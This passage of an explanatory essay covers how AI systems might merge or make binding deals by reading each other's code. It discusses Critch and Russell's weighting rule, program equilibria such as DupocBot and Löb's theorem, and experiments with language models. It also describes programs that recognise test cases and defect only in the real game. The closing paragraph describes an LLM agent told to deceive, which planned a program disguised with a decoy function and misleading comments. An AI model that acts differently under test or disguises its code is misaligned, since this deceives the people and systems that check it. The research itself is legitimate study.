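Another problem with averaging probabilities is that the successor's beliefs depend on whether the AIs merge before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose A gives a theory a 90% chance of being true, B gives it 10%, and the new evidence is twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. If they merge before seeing the evidence, their successor starts at 50% and moves to about 67%. If they see it first, A moves to about 95% and B to about 18%, and a successor that averages them starts at about 56%.

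Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that, given a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, a group can avoid this only by combining values linearly and beliefs geometrically. With equal weights, geometric averaging means multiplying the two members' probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling so the results add up to one. In this example, it gives 50% before the evidence and 67% after it, whichever day A and B merge. But this doesn't solve the duel problem. If each gentleman is 85% sure of winning, the geometric average is also an even chance, and the planner still calls off the duel.

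### Weights that follow the forecasts

A and B can avoid these problems if their successor doesn't have to hold a single set of beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what a machine should do for two owners who disagree about the world and want a Pareto optimal deal.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each of them values no cake at 0, half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They both prefer the second arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

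A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't carry out this bet. It gives everything to Bob if Alice's weight is below one third, halves the cake if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives everything to Alice if it is above two thirds. At exactly one third, halving the cake and giving it all to Bob are equally good, so the robot could let the colour decide between them, but Alice would still never get more than half. At exactly two thirds, Bob would never get more than half, so no fixed weight gives both of them 27.

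Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto optimal machine has to maximise the following sum each time it acts:

w(A) × P(A) × EU(A) + w(B) × P(B) × EU(B)

Here w(A) is A's starting weight, and P(A) is the probability that A's original beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far. EU(A) is the action's expected utility for A's goal, according to A's beliefs updated on those observations. The terms for B are defined the same way. So the machine uses each AI's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that AI's goal, and it shifts weight toward the AI whose beliefs better predicted the observations.

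Suppose A and B start with equal weights, A gives an event a 90% chance, B gives it 10%, and it happens. A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to one, they are 0.9 and 0.1. If a second event turns out the same way after the same forecasts, A's weight rises to about 0.99. In the cake example, if Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 and cutting it in half is worth 20, so she gets all of it.

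The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is as if the machine didn't know which of two worlds it was in, one where A's beliefs about the world are correct and only A's goal counts, and one where the same is true of B. The starting weights are its probabilities for the two worlds. When something happens that A expected and B did not, the machine becomes more confident that it is in A's world. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, points out that the resemblance is only algebraic. The machine is settling a bet rather than learning whose goal is better. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* also describes the rule as a bet on what the machine will observe next.

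The bets can be very large. Suppose A and B have linear utilities and equal starting weights, and each is 90% sure that the other is wrong about some event. Their successor will give all 120 units to whichever turns out to be right, so each expects 108 units. These expectations add up to 216 units, so at least one AI will get less than it expects. Such bets make the merger look more attractive to both AIs beforehand, but an overconfident AI can lose nearly all its influence over the successor, however they set the starting weights.

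If A and B agree about everything, P(A) and P(B) are always equal and the weights never change. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case of Critch and Russell's rule. The rule also works for any number of owners, and Critch notes that the owners can be combined one after another in any order, as Dai's chain of mergers would require.

The proof assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical, since people who learn that someone disagrees with them should usually change their minds a little. A and B might share so much evidence that they had little left to bet on. But if A can hide its beliefs, the theorem doesn't apply, and A could perhaps arrange bets it already knew it would win.

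When a reader brought up Critch's result in 2019, Dai replied that it might be possible to set the problem aside. AIs able to merge would use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning if two AIs use such a procedure, so does the AI they merge into. Theorists already look for procedures that are closed under self-modification, so that an AI using one has no reason to rewrite itself to use another. Dai suspected that updateless decision theory, which Dai had proposed earlier, might already be closed under merging, but hadn't spent much time on the question. Dai also left aside uncertainty about mathematical facts, as Critch's paper does.

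An AI that follows updateless decision theory chooses a complete plan in advance, covering everything it might observe, and sticks to it. Critch and Russell's own mathematics gives Dai's suggestion some support. The weights have to shift only if the machine recalculates the best action after each observation. If it chooses a whole plan at the start, fixed weights are enough, as long as it judges each owner's expected utility by that owner's beliefs. With equal weights, the bet "red to Alice, green to Bob" has a value of 27, compared with 20 for always cutting the cake in half and 15 for always giving it to the same person. An updateless robot would therefore choose the bet without changing its weights, and Bob would still get nothing when the cake turned out to be red.

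## Why can reading each other's code make a promise binding?

When the cake turns out to be red, Bob would rather not have made the bet. He can't back out, because the robot already holds the cake. Two AIs that haven't merged have no such robot, so each can break its word whenever it would benefit from doing so. If they can read each other's code, though, they may be able to make promises that neither can break.

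### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs

Game theorists usually study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game behind Dai's construction service. A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

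Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because A still does better by defecting after promising to cooperate. If they expected to play again, each could punish the other for defecting, but there is only one round.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has players submit computer programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other before it acts. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

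In the original game, A's choice has no effect on B's. In the new one, if A submits a different program, B's program reads something different and may act differently. A's promise is the program itself, so A has no later chance to break it. This assumes that the code B reads is the code that runs, which is much harder to ensure in practice than in theory.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

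Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Later researchers named it CliqueBot. If A and B both submit it, the texts match and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. So neither has a reason to switch. Oesterheld (2022) reports in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that Preston McAfee had already found this program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

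CliqueBot is so fragile that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python (Critch, 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it.

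This fragility is less of a problem for two AIs planning a merger. In *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld notes that players who can talk first can agree on which program to submit. A and B already have to agree on the whole text of S, the program for their joint successor. Fragility matters more for AIs that have never negotiated and whose programs were written separately, perhaps years apart.

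### Cooperating on proof

It would be better to judge the other program by what it does than by how its author wrote it. A program could run the other and copy its choice, but if both do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever, so neither reaches a choice.

Barasz and colleagues' alternative is a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. They call it FairBot, but a later name, DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", describes it better. DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because the proof is easy to find. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, such as one that always defects, because there is no proof to find.

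The outcome is much harder to predict when two DupocBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that, over several talks, they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

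In fact they cooperate, because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P.

Even a reliable system can't prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for every statement P. Suppose P is "1 = 2". Proving "if 1 = 2 has a proof, then 1 = 2" would amount to proving that the system never proves 1 = 2, and so that it contains no contradictions. Kurt Gödel had shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself. So a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only if it can also prove P.

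For the two DupocBots, let P be "both programs cooperate". Anybody who reads their code can see that if P has a proof, then P is true, since each program would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem then guarantees that P does have a proof. The argument behind it, which Critch and colleagues outline for this case, goes as follows:

1. Write a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
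2. Suppose the sentence has a proof. Then the system can also prove that it has one, by checking the proof. From the two together, the system can prove that both programs cooperate.
3. If the system can prove that both programs cooperate, each program will find the proof and cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what the sentence claims, so we have just proved it.
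5. The sentence therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

Neither AI has to cooperate first, because the proof that both will cooperate doesn't depend on either having already done so. Finding the proof leads both to cooperate, which makes its conclusion true, and a machine can check the proof.

A real program can't search forever, so it needs a limit on the length of the proofs it considers. With a limit of ten characters, DupocBot would defect even against a program that always cooperates, because the proof that its opponent cooperates wouldn't fit. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that two DupocBots still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. The two programs can also be written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues found that they can use different proof systems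 under certain conditions.

Trying every possible text until one is a valid proof could take far too long, because the time needed grows exponentially with the proof's length. But checking a proof is quick, and Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the right proof first, they will finish in a fraction of a second. A could presumably send B a suggested proof along with its code.

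Critch and colleagues also imagine a version with two companies that have thoroughly inspected each other's rules, culture and staff. Each has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. The companies sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, which triggers both policies even though it isn't a contract and adds no means of enforcement. But a company's policy is a much weaker guarantee than a program's code. Krafton, for example, promised to leave the studio's leaders in control, yet its chief executive still looked for a way out.

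DupocBot cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake, because many things in the world behave like unconditional cooperators without deserving anything in return. For example, a cold virus could in theory mutate and put you in hospital, and it almost certainly won't, but you don't owe it help spreading to your friends. Barasz and colleagues' improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot, and exploits unconditional cooperators.

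### Cooperating by simulation

The simple idea of running the other program and copying its action can also be repaired. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action.

Suppose A and B both submit this program with its probability set to 10%. A's program has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs B's program, which has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs A's, and so on. The chain ends after ten runs on average and has only about a 0.5% chance of exceeding fifty. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to the first program. So both programs always cooperate, although each does so immediately only 10% of the time.

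If B submits a program that always defects, A's program cooperates 10% of the time and defects the other 90%. B then gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The probability of cooperating with a defector has to be small, because at 60% B would get 3.4 by always defecting. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In A's program, the earlier rounds are only simulated.

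This program doesn't need to understand the other one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) argue in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this is a big advantage when the other program is something like a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. But simulation works less well with more players, which matters if AIs are supposed to merge in large groups. With three players, each program has to run two others. If each has a 10% chance of stopping without simulating, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the number keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they agree on how deep the simulation should go.

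Programs with different designs can cooperate. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that DupocBot, PrudentBot, the simulating program and a fourth design all cooperate with one another, while CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. PrudentBot needs a small adjustment first, because the simulating program occasionally cooperates even with a program that always defects. PrudentBot has to accept a high probability of defection against that program instead of requiring certainty.

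### What programs can enforce

Cooperation is only one of the outcomes that programs can make stable. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem* showing that an outcome can be a program equilibrium if it meets two conditions. It must be feasible, meaning that the players could produce it by some choice of strategies, and it must give each player at least as much as that player can guarantee itself when the others try to minimize its payoff.

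The proof uses a longer version of CliqueBot that contains the agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If all the programs match, each plays its part in the plan. If one player's program is different, the others punish that player as severely as they can.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A and B can each guarantee themselves 1 by defecting, so any feasible outcome that gives both at least 1 can be an equilibrium, even a very unequal one. In the podcast, Oesterheld gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. If B is the one who always cooperates, A gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 and B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B would like A to cooperate more often, but if B submits a different program, A's will always defect and B will get at most 1. Choosing among these equilibria is a bargaining problem.

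Code reading also makes threats as binding as promises, so A can end up with less than the 60 units it makes without a deal in the running example. Suppose B could sabotage A's factories and leave A with 40 units however A responded. Then there is an equilibrium in which A gets only 45, because B's program will attack if A submits any program other than the one that accepts 45. The attack might hurt B badly too, but B can't change its program after submitting it. The amount A can guarantee itself may therefore be well below the disagreement point.

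### Why merging can enforce the same deals

In a 2009 post, Dai conjectured that merging and code reading make the same agreements possible. Two readers of the post proved the two-player case by modeling each idea as a game.

In the merging game, A and B each name a joint plan for what both will do and a fallback for themselves. The joint machine carries out the plan if they both name the same one; otherwise, each plays its own fallback. In the code-reading game, they submit programs that read each other's code.

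Any deal that holds in the merging game also holds in the code-reading game. A and B can write the plan into both programs and have each program play its fallback if the other doesn't contain the same plan.

Conversely, if a pair of programs is an equilibrium, each AI gets at least what it can guarantee itself, since otherwise it would submit a program that secured more. So in the merging game, A and B can both name the equilibrium's outcome as their plan. A chooses as its fallback whatever holds B down to the amount B can guarantee itself, and B does the same to A. Then neither can gain by naming a different plan.

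This proof has a problem when the deal involves chance. In the earlier example with linear utilities, A and B wanted a lottery that gave A all 120 units 62.5% of the time and B all of them otherwise. A joint machine can run one lottery, but two separate programs that each ran their own independently would pick different winners 47% of the time. They need *correlated play*, in which both act on the same random result.

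One of the readers found a way for separate programs to do this. A and B each pick a whole number from 0 to 7 at random and write it into programs that are otherwise identical. Each program adds the two numbers, divides by 8 and takes the remainder. A wins if the remainder is 0 to 4, and B wins if it is 5 to 7. For example, if A picks 6 and B picks 7, the sum is 13 and the remainder is 5, so B wins in both programs. As long as A picks at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever B picks, so B can't improve its chances.

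Dai noticed that the trick works only if A and B submit their programs at the same time. If B saw A's number first, B could pick a number that made it win. Dai thought the programs would need some cryptographic method to prevent this, such as having both sides lock in their numbers before revealing them. With a joint machine, A and B can just write the lottery into its code. Tennenholtz's folk theorem doesn't cover shared lotteries, and the paper leaves mixtures of programs for later study.

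The result still holds if A and B can decide at the end whether to hand over their resources, as in Dai's construction service. So, in theory, A and B don't have to merge to get the deals that a merger would enforce. But the result only covers which deals can hold, not how much effort each method takes or how likely the AIs are to find a deal. The merging game is about as fragile as CliqueBot, since both sides have to name exactly the same plan, whereas DupocBot can cooperate with programs written by people its own author has never met.

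### When a program's behaviour is hard to predict

Even very short programs can do the opposite of what their authors would expect. CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks friendlier than DupocBot because it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. But Critch and colleagues proved that two CupodBots with high enough limits will defect against each other. As before, if there is a proof that both defect, both will find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

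The logic doesn't depend on which action is better for the players. Oesterheld explains in the podcast that we could rename the actions "A" and "B", and the two programs would still take whichever action they had tried to prove they would take. A programmer who wants cooperation should therefore make the program look for proofs of cooperation. Critch and colleagues give similar advice to institutions that are about to reveal how they work. If two institutions cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, more openness could make both defect.

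It is harder to tell what will happen when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Critch and colleagues guessed that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it and listed it as an open problem. Although the two programs look like mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, that isn't enough to show that they will do opposite things, because the swap doesn't extend to the proof checker that both programs use.

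Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, later settled the question by building a proof system that treats the two actions identically. It represents one action by 0 and the other by 1, but its axioms don't specify which is which. Swapping the two actions throughout any proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length.

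DupocBot therefore finds a proof that CupodBot will cooperate exactly when CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot will defect. If both searches succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate. That is impossible in a system that proves only true statements, so both searches fail and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing. This happens whatever limit they share.

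Duclaux and colleagues also resolved several of the other open problems and found a mistake in one of the earlier paper's examples. They checked all their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The work took roughly two months and about 159,000 lines of code, most of which was written by AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models.

Some games remain unsolved because it can be harder to prove that a search failed than to run it. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, up to some length, that it will defect against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The search has to fail, since a successful one would mean that the system had proved something false, so the program defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same length limit, there would be a proof within the limit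 that this program defects, and its search would have found it. So for some failed searches, every proof of the failure must be longer than the limit.

This can matter even when the other program is cooperative. One of their examples, CupodTrollBot, searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates, so it cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate back, DupocBot would have to prove, within its own limit, that CupodTrollBot's search with the same limit finds nothing. Whether such a short proof exists is tied to an open problem about how long a system's proofs of its own consistency have to be. Until that problem is solved, we can't say whether these two programs get 3 each or DupocBot gets 5 and CupodTrollBot gets nothing. Giving DupocBot a much higher limit would help, but two programs that check each other can't both have the higher limit. A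 and B would do better to write programs that cooperate when they find a proof, as DupocBot does, than programs that cooperate when they fail to find one.

No program is best against every opponent, either. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any program, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. They don't expect such opponents to arise naturally, but two AIs that can read each other's code could reward or punish each other for any feature of it.

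Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet show that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because the theory assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and the computations could be impossibly long. Oesterheld similarly questions which real programs anyone can prove things about. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs, and hoping that something like Löb's theorem applies to those beliefs too. Critch and colleagues took a small step in this direction with a version of DupocBot that needs to prove only that the other program will cooperate with at least some probability, such as 95%, and then cooperates with that probability itself. Two of these programs cooperate with each other at least 90% of the time, but they still need proofs about the probabilities.

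Code reading can also fail when each AI sees only part of the other's program. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if players don't choose their programs at random, and each can always change what its program does undetected, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. Suppose B can only run A's program on a set of test cases, not read it. If A can recognise the tests, it can submit a program that cooperates in all of them and defects in the real game. If B can do the same to A, both defect and get 1 each, as they did originally.

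## What have experiments with agents that read each other's code found?

B can punish A for defecting only if B's program receives different information when A's program defects. Duclaux and colleagues built their theorem about partial code reading on this point. In their model, B's program receives a *belief* about A's code, which is a list of programs that A might have submitted, with a probability for each. The belief gives A's real program a probability of 100% when there is full transparency, and when there is none, B's program receives the same belief whatever A submits.

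A has *undetectable deviations* if it can always swap its program for one that looks the same to B and takes whatever action A wants. If both programs cooperate and A swaps in a lookalike that defects, B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and A gets 5 instead of 3. So code reading adds no new stable outcomes when both AIs have undetectable deviations and neither picks its program at random.

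In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one AI can deviate undetected. If A can always defect unnoticed, then A defects in every equilibrium of this kind, as the first half of the proof shows. B then does better by defecting too, however well A can read B's code.

### Eight programs in competition

To see what happens when code reading does work, Duclaux and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Each player chooses from eight programs. One always cooperates and one always defects. DupocBot and CupodBot search for proofs, as before. The other four run the opponent against simple test programs and decide from the results. TitForTatBot, for example, checks how the opponent plays against the program that always cooperates, then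 makes the same move.

With full transparency, this game has three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, they always defect and get nothing. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which each player picks at random among three of the programs. In that equilibrium, both cooperate 11 times out of 18, and each gets 1.5 on average.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot at least one time in nine. Suppose B chooses only between DupocBot and the program that always cooperates. If B picked DupocBot a third of the time, A would average (2/3) × 3 = 2 by always defecting, the same as by cooperating, so A would defect if B picked DupocBot any less often.

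Duclaux and colleagues then started with 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs and let any program that earned more than the average become more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot, TitForTatBot and the program that always cooperates all survived, because each earns a payoff of 2 against the others. Defectors can easily invade a population made up only of unconditional cooperators.

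This result depends a little on which programs are available. When Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One troll cooperates with every program except DupocBot, which helps DupocBot's main rival, the program that always defects. The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight programs depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. The main results assume that the relevant proofs are too long to find. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

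### How much each side needs to see

In the next set of simulations, each program received a belief about its opponent that gave more probability to programs similar to the real one. In one version, programs counted as similar if they took the same action against most opponents; in the other, they did if their source code was similar. Each program cooperated only if its belief gave enough probability to opponents that it would cooperate with. Duclaux and colleagues call the required probability the program's *caution*, so a program with a caution of 0.8 requires a probability of at least 80%.

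Transparency here means the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at 47% transparency. At 48%, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. With eight equally likely programs, 48% transparency is roughly like narrowing the candidates to three.

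The more cautious the programs are, the more they need to know:

| Caution | Transparency needed, similar behaviour | Transparency needed, similar source code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

The jump from defection to cooperation is probably so sudden because all eight programs use the same cut-off, which means a tiny increase in transparency can change several decisions at once. A population of AIs with different cut-offs might change more gradually.

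More transparency also doesn't always increase cooperation. In three narrow ranges at low transparency, populations cycled among four of the programs, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time. Under the opposite assumption about proof lengths, the more cautious programs can sometimes cooperate fully at low transparency, lose that ability as transparency rises, and regain it as transparency rises further. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

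### Cooperating on a similarity score

A and B may be able to cooperate with much less information. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studied programs that receive a single number measuring how differently they make the decision at hand.

In one example, two AIs, A and B, each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each AI chooses a threshold and cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate and get 3 each.

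Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap of 0.1 makes A defect 20% of the time, but also makes B defect 10% of the time. A gains 1 whenever it defects and loses 3 whenever B does, so its average payoff is 3 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 2.9. A can't become less cooperative than B without also looking different from B, so B can detect the change without ever reading A's code.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, with the right measure of difference, a single number can support the same deals as reading the full code. But in their proof, the number only indicates to each program whether the other is the exact one the deal requires, so the programs are about as fragile as CliqueBot.

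More natural measures allow a narrower range of outcomes. In symmetric games that meet a few conditions, any equilibrium that the players can't both improve on gives them equal payoffs. That would rule out lopsided deals like the one in which B always cooperates and A cooperates only 60% of the time. It wouldn't determine how A and B should divide their 120 units, because a merger between an AI with 60 units and one with 30 isn't symmetric.

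Neural networks have trouble finding this kind of cooperation by trial and error. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −5. The two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. All 26 pairs that started from scratch ended at or near mutual defection. A network benefits from cooperating only with similar programs if the other network already does the same, and a randomly initialized network almost never does.

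Another 28 pairs of networks first practised against copies of themselves and against random opponents, and learned to cooperate with the copies and defect against the others. After this practice they cooperated almost fully, but they quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. In the end, 26 of the pairs partly cooperated, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8.

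In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) found a similar obstacle in a simpler model. Each player chooses a number, and its chance of cooperating depends on both numbers. Its own number has a weight of 1, and the weight on the other player's number is called the *coupling*.

Suppose A and B each cooperate half the time, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If A becomes one percentage point more likely to cooperate, this change alone lowers A's average payoff by 0.015. With a coupling of 0.5, it also makes B half a percentage point more likely to cooperate, which raises A's average payoff by 0.0175, so A gains overall. The two effects balance at a coupling of 3/7, or about 0.43. Players who start near 50% cooperation and adjust their probabilities in small steps move toward cooperation when the coupling is above 3/7 and toward defection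 when it is below.

But players can move toward cooperation and still have a reason to leave it. At a coupling of 0.7, one player could gain about 1 by abandoning full cooperation and choosing a very different number, while at 1.5 neither player can gain by leaving. The model also fixes the coupling in advance, so A can't submit a program that ignores B. When Todorov and colleagues let the players learn the coupling too, starting from zero, the players did not reliably find cooperation.

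### Language models as readers

A program that can interpret unfamiliar code would be more useful than one that needs a proof or a similarity score. Early attempts went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code before playing, the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. More recently, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposed using language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately.

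Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They asked each model whether each of 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the class names, which might have given the answer away. When they scrambled nearly all the other names too, its accuracy was 84.2%. Random guessing would give about 50%. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices. The newest models in the test are more than a year old, and current ones would probably score higher.

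Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents used Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025. Some had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive the opponent where it helped. Each pair played ten matches. Before each match, the agents could study their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own, and the new programs could read each other during play. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and each loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

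All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. The selfish and deceptive agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulation where the more successful types became more common, selfish agents took over completely in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of only cooperative agents and populations of only deceptive agents were both stable.

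Code reading may not have caused much of this cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which works without code reading because each match has ten rounds. In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar code. Pairs of these programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, but they also played repeated rounds, so they could respond to each other's past moves.

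Glass used newer models and had players submit strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. One player has some money and either splits it equally with the other player or keeps it all, depending on the other's strategy. A language model reads both strategies and works out what the first player's strategy requires. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the main tournament, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 later judged the same strategies.

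In the main tournament, the best of nine strategies was to share with anyone who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. When two copies of the winning strategy meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with the rule, and reading the two documents step by step doesn't determine which the copies will do. DupocBot needs Löb's theorem to resolve this circularity, while Claude simply decided that they would share.

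However, the game favors cooperation. Each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, so with a pot of 60, a player gains about five times as much value from receiving half as it loses by giving half away. The judge also carried out every strategy as written, so a player couldn't describe one strategy and follow another.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models cooperate with players similar to themselves. They gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. Without mention of similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at high scores, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku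 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

The models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. If the other player defects the rest of the time, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected payoff is three times the score for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when the score is above one third. A few models assumed instead that the other player would make the opposite choice the rest of the time, which raises the cut-off to 5/7, or about 71%.

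Some models responded to the similarity score regardless of its source. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted even to scores that were only random noise, which would be easy to exploit. In practice, a similarity score would probably come from earlier tests, which leaves the same loophole as judging a program by its test cases.

### From short programs to whole AIs

The failures to learn cooperation probably make mergers look harder than they would be. The neural networks had to find cooperation by chance while adjusting to each other in small steps. Two AIs capable of planning a merger could discuss it first and agree to use a program they had read about, such as DupocBot.

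Reading a program correctly 88% of the time might be enough to make cooperation the better choice in a small game. Suppose A cooperates if its reader predicts that B's program will cooperate, and defects otherwise. At 88% accuracy, B averages 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 with a program that cooperates and 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48 with one that defects. B does better by cooperating as long as the reader is right more than 5/7 of the time.

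This calculation treats the reader's mistakes as random, but B would look for a program that the reader gets wrong. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's 239 programs came from a research library, and their authors had no reason to disguise them. But in the Coin Game, one of the deceptive agents planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and exploit it, disguised by a decoy function and comments describing a simple greedy rule. The finished program left out the decoy and the comments but still made the prediction, under harmless-looking names. A more capable AI would presumably disguise its program better.

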